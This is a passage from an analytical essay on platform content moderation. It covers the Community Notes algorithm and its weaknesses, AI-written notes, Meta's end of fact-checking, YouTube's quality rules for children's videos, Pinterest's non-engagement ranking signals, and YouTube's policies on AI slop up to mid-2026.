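The rules were also easy to evade. An administrator could cancel a strike by deleting the post, even if most of its audience had already seen it. A group that shared a false story every 100 days would never have two strikes within 90 days. The researchers suggested counting a deleted post as half a strike and also penalizing four strikes in 360 days, which would catch that group.

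### How Community Notes chooses a note

Twitter began testing its system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and renamed it Community Notes in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Volunteers write a short note on a post they think is misleading, and other volunteers rate it. X shows the note to everyone if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

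At first the system recommended any note that at least 84 percent of raters found helpful, a rule that an organized group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement they built at Twitter. It predicts each rating with the formula

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here r is the predicted rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The term μ is the average tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, iᵤ is this rater's leniency, and iₙ is the note's general helpfulness. The last term is high when the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, matches the note's, fₙ. The software has no data on anyone's politics. It infers viewpoints from past ratings, giving similar values to people who tend to agree. In practice, most raters with negative values lean left, and most with positive values lean right.

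In the 2022 version, Twitter published a note if iₙ, its general helpfulness score, was at least 0.40. The software picks values that bring its predictions close to the actual ratings, while penalizing large values. The penalty on iₙ is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints, so the software attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can and to general helpfulness only for what remains.

As an invented example, suppose μ is 0.3, every rater has average leniency (iᵤ = 0), and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1.

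| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Share of all raters | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | −0.5 | 0 |
| General helpfulness, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

For note A, the formula must give 1 for the left and 0 for the right, so 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 0. Adding the two equations gives iₙ = 0.2. For note B, both sides average 0.8, so the viewpoint term fₙ is 0 and iₙ = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The penalties would lower both scores slightly. The old 84 percent rule would have published note A and withheld note B.

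If instead no right-leaning rater had looked at note A, the only condition would be iₙ − fₙ = 0.7, which many pairs of values satisfy. Because the penalty on iₙ is heavier, the solution with the smallest total penalty attributes five-sixths of the 0.7 to viewpoint and leaves iₙ at about 0.12, so unanimous praise from one side is not enough.

### Why few readers see a note

Notes affect the people who see them. In a survey experiment in April 2022, Twitter users who saw a note chosen by the formula were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post than users who saw only the post. In tests on the live site, notes made people 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, cites a later study in which reposts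 fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. It cites another in which notes reduced spread by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds of the author deleting the post. It also cites a check of notes about Covid-19 vaccines, which found 97 percent entirely accurate. Accuracy may be lower on subjects with fewer authoritative sources, such as footage from a war.

But most proposed notes never appear. The Oversight Board cites a study of X from 2021 to early 2025 in which only 8.3 percent of proposed notes reached the public, after an average delay of 26 hours. In another study, 74 percent of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. During the riots that followed the 2024 Southport stabbings in Britain, five high-profile accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, and only one of those posts received a note.

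The delay greatly reduces a note's effect on a post's total spread. If a post has already received 80 percent of its reposts when the note appears, cutting the rest by 46 percent lowers the total by only about 9 percent (0.2 × 0.46).

Requiring agreement between opposing sides also gives an organized minority something close to a veto. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note correcting a claim that an account called Shadow of Ezra made about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost that status. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused this, but simulations suggest that they could have. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the algorithm suppresses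 a substantial fraction of genuinely helpful notes. The Oversight Board cites research in which bad raters making up only 5 to 20 percent of all raters could block the notes they targeted.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes, while leaving the ratings to people. Eight AI accounts were soon writing between 5 and 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of the notes the public saw in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues report that by June a single AI writer built by SpaceXAI was producing 52 percent of published notes. The total number of notes published each day by humans and AI rose by 86 percent in the year after the first AI writer joined.

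Raters seem to like AI-written notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) used 108,169 ratings to compare 1,614 notes that its own AI writer submitted on X over three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, though the gap was smallest among right-leaning raters. Yet only 13 percent of the AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. X lets AI writers see a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

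R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes appeared, which seems to contradict this. But it compared AI notes with human notes on all posts, including many that few people saw or wanted a note on. Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer to the human writers because it compares notes on the same post.

The SpaceXAI writer learns from what raters found helpful in the past. One model drops posts that are unlikely to end up with a published note, and another deletes a proposed note, sometimes after only three ratings, if it is likely to be rejected. This uses volunteers' time efficiently, since the writer produced 52 percent of published notes with 22 percent of all ratings. But it also trains the software to look for corrections that people will accept, which are not always the most important ones.

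X can still accurately say that its users decide which notes appear, but the company's own software now proposes most of those that do and chooses which posts to write notes for. People still write notes too, and 30 percent of posts with a published note have no AI proposal.

### Meta's announcement of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and introduce a system like X's Community Notes. Meta also stopped scanning new posts for most rule violations, loosened its hate speech rules to allow some dehumanizing remarks about immigrants and transgender people, and lifted its limits on political content.

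Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, titled the announcement "More speech, fewer mistakes". He argued that fact-checkers' own biases affected what they chose to check, and that a program meant to inform people too often became a tool for censorship. He also wrote that Meta was demoting "too much content that our systems predict might violate our standards" and would drop most of those demotions. Platformer then learned from an internal document that Meta had told its ranking teams to stop penalizing misinformation, although no replacement was ready.

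Meta's stated fear of mistakes is a good reason to stop demoting posts based on a prediction alone, but a weaker reason to stop demoting posts that a fact-checker has examined and rated false, since the author could appeal. Bias among fact-checkers, another stated reason, would be a problem in any country, yet Meta kept the program outside the United States. Platformer's explanation, that Meta wanted to please the incoming administration, fits both the timing and the limit to the United States.

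Meta based its notes on X's published algorithm, but the change from fact-checking involved more than a new set of judges.

| | Fact-checking, outside the United States | Community Notes, in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Professional organizations | Volunteers who usually disagree with one another |
| What they can address | Factual claims, except those by politicians | Any public post that is not an advertisement, including opinions and politicians' posts |
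| Effect on the post's reach | Demotion, and no recommendations | None |
| Effect on the author | Strikes for repeated false posts | None |
| Appeal | Yes | No |

Facebook's earlier methods all changed what people saw in their feeds. A Community Note leaves the post where it is and appears as a banner that readers must tap to read in full. With notes, Meta has given up demoting posts as well as judging them. Politicians are no longer exempt either, probably because a note does not reduce their reach.

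### What has happened since

In September 2025 Meta reported that it had published only about 6 percent of proposed notes, a slightly smaller share than X. That November it asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expanded the program. Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* (2025) points out that Meta did not have to follow the advice. The few summary figures Meta gave the Board in confidence were not enough to judge how well notes work in the United States. Outside researchers also lost CrowdTangle, the tool used in the study of groups that were repeat offenders, when Meta shut it down in August 2024.

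The Board neither endorsed nor opposed expansion. It advised Meta to leave out countries in crisis or conflict, and to wait in repressive countries until it could show that governments could not identify contributors. It also doubted that notes could be Meta's main answer to harmful misinformation, because too few appear, and too late. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organizations, welcomed the opinion for that reason. In its reply, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta agreed only in part to the Board's main recommendation and stressed that it still removes misinformation likely to cause imminent physical harm or disrupt elections.

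In September 2026 Meta began recruiting Community Notes contributors in 16 Latin American countries. It plans to publish notes there once it is confident in the product, while "transitioning away from our third-party fact checking program" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*). Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

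The Oversight Board (2026) responded that notes should not directly replace fact-checking. It said that some of the 16 countries posed the risks it had warned about, and that Meta had not yet sent the promised report on how it would weigh those risks. The 16 countries include Nicaragua and Venezuela, whose governments have jailed critics. For now Meta is only signing up contributors in these countries, but being identified as a contributor could put someone in danger even before any notes appear.

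### Is agreement a neutral standard?

Supporters of notes argue that agreement between people who usually disagree is as close to neutral as a platform can get. The formula treats notes on every subject alike, and on X anyone can inspect the code and data. Fact-checkers have a harder time persuading both sides. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70 percent of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favor one side, and a correction does little good if half its readers dismiss it. When Twitter tested its formula against simpler ways of choosing notes, Democrats found the formula's choices about 3 points more helpful and Republicans about 10.

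Critics object that the formula measures agreement rather than truth. Note A in the example above could be completely accurate and still stay hidden as long as one side rejected it. In R Street's data, 5.7 percent of human-written notes on politics appeared, compared with 11.2 percent of notes on celebrities and entertainment. Research submitted to the Oversight Board found that roughly half of published notes concerned "soft news", such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on charged political events often went unpublished.

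Agreement can also produce a bad note. The formula places people on a single scale, which may not reflect the division that matters most in a country. If two large groups disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a minority, the formula could treat their agreement on a misleading note about that minority as consensus. The Board received some evidence of this from India, but could not say how common it is.

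The company also made choices that the raters never saw. Wojcik and colleagues set the heavy penalty on iₙ because they cared more about keeping bad notes out than letting good ones through, citing the "risks to our community and reputation". With a threshold of 0.15 instead of 0.40, note A would appear. Choosing to leave a falsehood uncorrected rather than publish a poor correction is a value judgment, though a defensible one, and it applies to every note rather than to a particular post.

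Some of the disagreement over political notes may come from how people write them. AI-written notes on politics appeared 15.8 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as human-written ones, and Li and Bakker's raters described the AI notes as more neutrally worded and better sourced. Part of the gap probably comes from which posts AI writers choose, but better wording might help more notes on contested facts pass the threshold without changing the rule.

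Requiring agreement is fairly neutral between the two sides that the formula detects, since neither can publish a note without the other. But it makes notes on disputed facts harder to publish than notes on undisputed ones. How much this matters depends on what else a platform does. A fact-checker can rate a disputed claim false even if half the country objects, and outside the United States Meta may then demote the claim. In the United States, if contributors cannot agree on a note, the claim keeps its full reach and carries no correction.

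Running both systems, as the Board and many fact-checkers recommend, would cover more of these cases. It would also protect the notes, which depend on the work of professional fact-checkers. One study the Board cites found that fact-checking organizations were the third most common source in notes worldwide. Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact are among the outlets that AI writers cite most. Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, but with less money.

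## Where platforms state quality standards openly: children's video and Pinterest

Meta and X leave disputed claims to volunteers, and YouTube demotes flat-earth videos under the vague name of "borderline content". YouTube is far more direct about children's videos. It publishes a list of what makes them bad, and it can cut the income of creators who make bad ones.

### Six faults and what they cost

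YouTube wrote its quality principles with specialists in child development. A video can fall short of them and still be allowed on the site. YouTube's *Best practices for kids & family content* lists six faults.

| Fault | What YouTube means by it |
| --- | --- |
| Heavily promotional | Mainly shows products, brands or logos, or encourages excessive buying, as unboxing videos do |
| Encouraging negative behavior | Encourages dangerous pranks, wastefulness, bullying, dishonesty or unhealthy eating |
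| Deceptively educational | Promises in its title or thumbnail to teach something, such as colors or numbers, and then doesn't |
| Hard to follow | Has a jumbled story, unclear sound, or no clear beginning, middle and end |
| Sensational or misleading | Shows untrue, exaggerated or bizarre things that may confuse young children, or piles up popular keywords |
| Strange use of children's characters | Puts familiar characters in inappropriate or risky situations |

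All six carry the same penalties. A video with one of these faults may earn little or no advertising money. A channel with "a strong focus" on such videos may lose its place in the YouTube Partner Program, which lets creators earn money on the site. Suppose a channel earns $1,000 a month from 50 equally popular videos. One unboxing video puts at most $20 of that at risk, but the channel can lose all $1,000 if reviewers decide it focuses on unboxing. YouTube tells creators that its reviewers cannot check every video, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme and its newest and most viewed videos.

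YouTube also uses the principles to choose videos for YouTube Kids, its app for children, and to decide what to recommend. It favors videos that encourage kindness, curiosity, imagination and everyday skills. YouTube demotes and demonetizes children's videos as it does other videos, but here creators can read the reasons.

### How YouTube came to publish a standard

In 2017 YouTube had a scandal over videos that looked like children's entertainment but contained violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing scenes. Wright, a YouTube vice president, announced in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that the company had removed ads from 3 million videos since June for showing family characters behaving offensively, and then from another 500,000. It had also closed more than 50 channels in a week. One was Toy Freaks, a skit channel with 8.5 million subscribers, according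 to Tubefilter (2017). Wright also promised a guide to making good family videos.

In early July 2019, YouTube changed its software to favor "quality family content" without telling creators. Engadget (2019) noted that YouTube had not explained how it defined quality, so at that point its standard was as secret as Facebook's publisher scores. PBS Kids and Mother Goose Club reportedly gained viewers, while one creator posted a chart showing a 98 percent fall in traffic in three days and asked, "Is it time to stop creating kids content?" Taipei Times (2019) reported that the lost viewers had not come back.

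The change came during talks with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as The Star's *YouTube overhauled its algorithms for kids’ content amid FTC talks* (2019) reported. In September 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle allegations that they had collected data on children without parental consent and used it to target advertising. According to the FTC, YouTube had told the toy maker Mattel that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11", but told an advertising company that it had no users under 13.

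The settlement concerned privacy and set no standard for the videos. But it required YouTube to let channel owners mark their videos as directed at children, which gave the company a defined class of videos it could apply special rules to. The settlement also made it much harder for YouTube to describe itself as a site for general audiences. In October 2021 YouTube announced that it would apply the quality principles to creators' income from November, as Kidscreen's *YouTube to demonetize ‘low quality’ kids content* (2021) reported.

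### Whether the videos improved

*Enabling a high quality kids experience & helping kids creators thrive* reports that viewing of high-quality content in YouTube Kids has risen by over 45 percent since YouTube began using the principles in the app's recommendations. This is YouTube's main evidence, but it is weak evidence of better videos. YouTube decides which videos count as high quality and recommends those more, so viewing of them should rise even if nobody makes a better one. If all viewing in the app had grown by 45 percent, the figure would also be consistent with children watching the same mix of videos as before. The app is also small beside the main site, where many children watch.

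YouTube gives examples of creators who changed course. Ryan's World started out reviewing toys, and its producer says the quality principles helped move the channel toward science experiments and imaginative skits. Another channel, TotoyKids, turned to original animated stories. YouTube picked both examples, so they may not be typical, but creators can only adapt in this way to a standard they know about.

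Independent evidence instead suggests that quality fell, though it concerns the privacy settlement, not the principles. In January 2020 YouTube stopped showing personalized ads on videos made for children and turned off features such as subscriber notifications. *COPPAcalypse*, by Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin and colleagues, compares children's channels with others among 5,066 top American channels, before and after the change. Relative to the others, the children's channels produced 18 percent less content. The original share of their content fell by 9 percent, manual captioning by 28 percent, and viewers' ratings by 9 percent. If the first two figures both hold for a typical channel, its original output fell by about a quarter (0.82 × 0.91 = 0.75).

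Views of the children's channels fell by 20 percent, and both production and viewing became more concentrated among the biggest of them. YouTube had begun favoring "quality" channels six months earlier, so some of that concentration may come from its ranking. The study measures quality by originality, captions and ratings, which are not YouTube's criteria. Still, it shows a difficulty with using money to enforce taste, because creators who earn less from advertising have less to spend on each video and less to lose when YouTube threatens to withdraw the ads.

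### Pinterest and the 2024 propositions

Pinterest publicly argues against ranking by engagement alone. It also uses in-app surveys and independent assessments of content quality, according to MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals*. With the University of California, Berkeley, and the Integrity Institute, it published a *Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals* and urged other companies to use them too. Its main argument, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, is that relying too much on engagement makes for a poor user experience. Pinterest openly uses the phrase "low-quality", but it defends the policy mostly as a service to users.

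Two Pinterest employees helped write the 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which collects the public evidence on such signals. The organizers drafted 20 propositions, and 18 participants spent eight hours revising them in an off-the-record discussion. The paper therefore relies on published studies, company statements and leaked documents. The support for its main propositions varies.

| Proposition | Public evidence | Strength |
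| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking by predicted engagement raises retention | Long experiments at Facebook, Instagram and Twitter | Strong, though the ranked feeds also filtered out poor content |
| Giving weight to quality often raises retention in the long run | One experiment each at Facebook and YouTube | Fairly good for clickbait and tabloid-style videos |
| Quality and engagement often conflict | Leaked Facebook analyses and several studies of shared posts | Good, especially for politics and health |
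| Posts that draw engagement from a varied audience tend to be better | A Facebook study of comments, and Community Notes | Suggestive |
| Ranking by predicted survey answers helps retention | None that is clear, only platforms' private reports | Weak |
| Negative feedback, such as closing a post, identifies poor content | Facebook analyses from 2022 | Fairly good, but from one company |
| Ranking changes rarely shift well-being or polarization measurably | Experiments lasting weeks or months | Good for individuals, unclear for society as a whole |
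| Explaining recommendations affects retention | Almost none | Very weak |

The second proposition matters most for a company's willingness to act, but it needs careful interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues count scores for nudity and toxicity as measures of quality, while the Facebook result came mainly from penalties on clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist to carry advertisements), so it provides little evidence about demoting abuse.

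Surveys have practical limits too. One platform reported that its predictions correlated with people's actual answers at only about 0.2, so they accounted for about 4 percent (0.2²) of the variation. Predictions this weak can help a company rank millions of posts, but they are a poor guide to one person's opinion of one post. People also give nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5. YouTube once dealt with this by using a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

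Negative feedback is easier to collect because the button is on every post. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on signals such as clicks on the X that closes a post. When it used the model in ranking, survey answers that a post was worth the user's time rose by 3.3 percent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

### Why quality loses in short tests

Short tests can make raising quality look bad for a platform, as they did with Facebook's penalties for clickbait. A second workshop, with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, examined how often such tests mislead. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that short experiments usually get the direction of an effect right. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. Changes to content quality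 are one of the few exceptions. The evidence includes the Facebook and YouTube experiments that the 2024 paper cites, and others. When Facebook sent users only the notifications it judged relevant, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

Even when short tests get the direction right, they can miss most of the effect. Participants said that a ranking change on social media may take about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size smoothly, a test of t days captures a share of 1 − 0.5^(t/30), or about 15 percent after one week and 28 percent after two. A manager who expects quality to benefit the company eventually must argue from test results that are small or have the wrong sign. Jonathan Stray, who helped write the 2024 paper, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that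 smaller platforms may not know that quality can benefit them, because companies keep their results from one another as trade secrets.

### Experiments with users' own answers

Recent experiments suggest that acting on some kinds of user feedback brings immediate benefits. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which Meta asked users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta trained a model on the answers and used it to move videos modestly up or down in the ranking. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Violations of Meta's rules fell by only 0.34 percent, which is unsurprising because someone fascinated by miracle cures could truthfully answer that a video about one matches their interests.

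Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asked viewers whether they were satisfied. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the question appeared on about 0.5 percent of views and that under 2 percent of those who saw it responded, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produced an answer. To keep clicks and watch time from outweighing these answers, the engineers trained a separate part of the model on them and used it to guide the main ranking. In a seven-day test in two settings, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 percent and watch time rose by about half a percent. Retention rose by only 0.04 percent, though a week is too short to measure it well.

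Neither company had to choose between pleasing users and keeping them, which makes such surveys easy to adopt. Other studies show the limits of asking users what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but might show people more views they already held. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults given coins to distribute among news sources gave more to the high-quality ones but did not engage with them more. Ranking news by how these users distributed their coins would therefore produce a quite different feed from ranking it by their engagement.

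The way a company asks users what they want also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) found that users rated posts more highly when researchers built their feeds from interviews about their preferences. Feeds that users specified through a structured form were not reliably better than the baseline. This suggests that feed controls may disappoint even the few people who use them.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five algorithms that promoted posts its researchers considered good because they were likely to inform people or bridge political divides. Over six months, hostility between party supporters fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of feelings toward each party, but participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. A company that adopted such a standard would have to defend it on grounds other than user satisfaction.

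### Why these judgments were easier to make

YouTube's engineers can hardly claim that a four-year-old's clicks show what is good for a four-year-old, so it is hard to accuse YouTube of paternalism for judging children's videos. YouTube also can't survey toddlers and present the results as the viewers' own choice, so its child development specialists provide some of the authority it would otherwise seek from users. YouTube has since written *Best practices for teen content*, although teenagers are more likely to object.

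The principles also avoid most partisan fights, because political parties don't campaign on issues like unboxing videos. But in 2021, according to Kidscreen, the list of good qualities included "diversity, equity and inclusion", a phrase that has become partisan in the United States. The current list has "Shows them the world" instead, and suggests characters with a range of ages, interests or backgrounds. YouTube may only have wanted plainer wording, but the new phrase is also much harder to attack.

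Advertisers generally approve of such standards, and YouTube reminds creators that they all earn less when advertisers lose trust. Toy companies may dislike the rule against heavy promotion, but when they pay a creator directly to show their dolls, they aren't buying ads from YouTube. Pinterest is in an even easier position, because many of its users are planning a kitchen or a wardrobe and its advertisers want to sell them the products for it.

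These conditions make it easier for a platform to state its quality standards openly, but they do not guarantee that it will. In July 2019 YouTube had the same young audience and the same advertisers, yet it told creators nothing about its standards.

### Commercially safe taste is still taste

Specialists in child development can judge whether a dangerous prank is likely to harm a child, but they have less authority over whether a story needs a beginning, a middle and an end. A nonsense rhyme or a dreamlike cartoon could count as "hard to follow", and a comedy whose hero lies and wastes food could count as encouraging bad behavior. YouTube says that nuance and context matter, but a creator who depends on advertising has good reason to avoid the risk and choose a safer subject, such as brushing teeth. The rule against confusing videos is more clearly useful against mass-produced ones, including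 those made with AI.

Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who also helped write the 2024 paper, told Hendrix in reply to a remark about social engineering, "Not making a choice is still a choice." Without quality principles, YouTube would favor whatever holds a small child's attention, and that would also reward some creators and ruin others. This is a good argument for having a standard, but it doesn't settle whose taste the standard should reflect or who should bear the losses when it changes. In 2019 some small producers lost most of their audience overnight, while established names such as PBS Kids gained.

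Publishing the principles helped creators see which ones they may have violated. YouTube also promises to tell creators in writing when it enforces its monetization rules. But they may still have to infer from a traffic chart that YouTube is recommending their videos less often.

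## AI slop and the language of authenticity, 2024–2026

YouTube tells makers of children's videos that confusing videos are often mass-produced or automatically generated. By 2025 generative AI, which produces text, pictures, sound and video on request, had made mass production cheap for everybody. AI slop, low-effort content made in bulk with such software, was reaching adults as well. YouTube had published no list of faults for adults' videos, but it had an old rule against repetition.

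### From "repetitious" to "inauthentic"

YouTube refuses to pay channels whose videos are nearly all alike. On July 15, 2025, it renamed this rule from "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content". It called the update minor and said that such videos had never been eligible to earn money. The rule covers content that "looks like it's made with a template" and varies little from video to video. It also covers content that is easy to reproduce in bulk. A channel that breaks the rule can lose all its YouTube income, including what it earns from videos that comply.

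The new name, "inauthentic," is odd because someone who films 200 nearly identical videos of a hydraulic press is being repetitive, but the videos aren't fake. The word criticizes a video while seeming only to describe where it came from, so YouTube could use it without calling the video bad.

YouTube's examples came closer to judging worth. The main test was whether the average viewer could tell that a channel's videos differed, and channels could reuse the same opening and ending. But its examples of content that could not earn money included content with "low educational value" and AI-generated videos that lack the creator's "original, authentic insights or perspective". Whether a video contains an insight is a matter of opinion, unlike whether it uses a template.

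YouTube decides what to remove under Community Guidelines that "apply to all content regardless of how it is made", according to its *Impersonation policy*.

### How much slop there is

The best-known estimates come from Kapwing, an American video-editing software company. It looked at the top 100 YouTube channels in each country, 15,000 in total, and found 278 that contained only AI slop, as Down (2025) reports in *Going down the tubes*. These channels had more than 63 billion views, and Kapwing estimated their income at about $117 million a year, or roughly $420,000 each. Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account, and 104 of the first 500 videos recommended to it were slop.

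The 1.9 percent figure is a share of channels and leaves out those that mix slop with other videos. The 20.8 percent figure is a share of recommendations to a single new account with no viewing history, so regular users may see much less slop or much more. Kapwing also decided what counted as slop, and because it sells video tools, it has some interest in where people draw the line between good and bad uses of them.

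Other figures are partial too. The music service Deezer said in spring 2026 that AI had generated nearly half of the tracks it received each day, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), but that figure counts uploads, not listening. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels, with close to two million subscribers, that imitated news reports using artificial presenters and some invented events.

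### Mohan's promise and the first closures

In a letter on January 21, 2026, Neal Mohan, now YouTube's chief executive, named fighting slop a top priority for the year (Bloomberg, *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026*, 2026). He also promised to support good AI content and wrote that the company had learned not to impose preconceived notions on creators. These statements are hard to reconcile, because reducing slop requires some notion of what it is.

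Mohan avoided the difficulty by treating slop as a kind of spam. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* quotes his promise to build on the systems YouTube already used against "spam and clickbait". Few people defend spam, and a company can identify much of it by how accounts behave.

By the end of the month, Kapwing reported that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels on its list were gone. Together they had over 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to The Express Tribune's *YouTube deletes 4.7 billion views worth of AI spam videos* (2026). Particle News reported that 11 of the channels had disappeared and five remained without videos. Kapwing was counting from outside YouTube, so its figures do not show which rule each channel broke or whether some owners deleted their own videos.

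Critics wanted YouTube to do more, and in April over 200 organizations wrote to the company and its owner, Google, about slop. One critic told Fortune (2026) that it was equally important to challenge how YouTube's design hooks users in ways that have little to do with AI. This objection applies to any rule about how videos are made, since a company could remove all the AI videos and still rank the rest by how well they hold attention.

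### Asking viewers, and the creators without faces

By June 2026 YouTube was testing a survey in which viewers rated AI slop on a five-point scale, as Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. Like Facebook's "good for the world" question, the survey delegates judgment to viewers, but its question is blunter. It also combines two questions, because "AI slop" describes both how a video was made and how poor it is. A viewer who dislikes all AI might give a carefully made AI film the worst rating, while another might forgive a dull video because it is obviously handmade.

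Even fairly perceptive viewers would flag some videos that are not slop, as a classifier does. If a fifth of videos are slop, close to Kapwing's share, and viewers flag 80 percent of the slop and 10 percent of everything else, a third of the flagged videos will not be slop. YouTube could reduce the effect of these mistakes by combining the ratings with other signals. Critics quoted in Constantin's article also worried that Google might use the answers to train its own video generators, which would then learn to make slop that viewers do not recognize.

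The mistakes would probably affect some creators more than others. "Faceless" channels, whose makers never appear on camera, existed long before generative AI and include narrated explainers and ambient videos. Their creators complain that YouTube's recommendations now favor on-camera hosts and the campaign against slop penalizes work they made entirely themselves. The available reports are anecdotal, so the size of the effect is unknown.

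YouTube's written rules make the complaint plausible. Under its separate policy on reused content, a channel may lose its income if reviewers "cannot clearly tell that you made the content", and the policy's list of acceptable videos includes those that mainly feature the creator. A face is therefore a proxy for human authorship, but a weak one, since many people make good videos without appearing in them. It gets weaker as AI presenters become more convincing.

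### Three classes of video that cannot earn money

In July 2026, YouTube divided the rule into three classes. The table takes its definitions and examples from Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026).

| Class | YouTube's definition | One of its examples | What a reviewer has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic or repetitive | Looks "made with a template", or feels repetitive after several videos from the channel | Characters who meet the same situation over and over, with the same outcome | Whether the videos differ enough |
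| Unsatisfying or off-putting | Relies on "emotionally manipulative formulas", is interchangeable with existing videos, or aims only to shock | A series of animals in exaggerated peril | Whether the emotion is cheap and the story makes sense |
| AI personas on sensitive topics | "presents itself as a human expert" on subjects such as health, law, money or politics | An AI "doctor" who praises wellness remedies | Whether viewers could mistake the character for a qualified person |

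The first class is mostly about how videos are produced, although it may be unclear how much variation is enough for a chess teacher who posts a puzzle every morning in the same layout. Stuff (2026) reports that Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, also called it repetitive to replicate tutorials that are already prominent on the site. That standard compares a channel's videos with other people's instead of with each other.

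The second class is a judgment of worth. Halprin's example was a video in which somebody puts an animal in danger in order to rescue it, and he said a channel making such videos would lose its income even if it used no AI. YouTube also listed content without "a clear narrative arc or logical progression". Videos for adults now face almost the same standard as videos for children, and a surreal comedy made of unrelated clips could fail it.

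YouTube can apply the rule for the third class without judging what the AI character says. Even an AI lawyer who gives correct advice cannot earn money. YouTube's stated reason is to protect viewers who may be confused, which is reasonable given the invented news reports that DFRLab found. But YouTube first had to choose which subjects were sensitive enough to need the rule.

### "This is not a new policy"

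A spokesperson told Tubefilter that the rules on earning money "have not changed". Halprin said the same in an interview with YouTube's creator liaison, according to Net Influencer. Journalists described the update inconsistently. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) said the changes took effect on July 16. Tubefilter first wrote that YouTube was replacing the name "inauthentic content". Another version of the Tubefilter article places the three classes under the existing inauthentic-content policy and calls the update "a communications fix".

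In a June 2026 copy of YouTube's rules, the section on inauthentic content did not mention animals in distress, emotional manipulation or AI doctors. But elsewhere on the page, YouTube said that videos should exist for viewers' enjoyment or education "rather than for the sole purpose of getting views". A reviewer could have used that sentence against nearly everything in the second class.

If YouTube is right that nothing changed, its reviewers were already judging whether videos were manipulative or pointless, under a policy whose name referred to authenticity. Otherwise, the company introduced new grounds for cutting creators' income and called them a clarification. The first explanation is more charitable and fits Cunningham's account better, since it means the public wording concealed the judgment.

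The new wording is still an improvement for creators. Someone who makes videos of kittens in danger can learn from it what is wrong with the videos, which the word "inauthentic" would not have explained.

### The 130,000 channels

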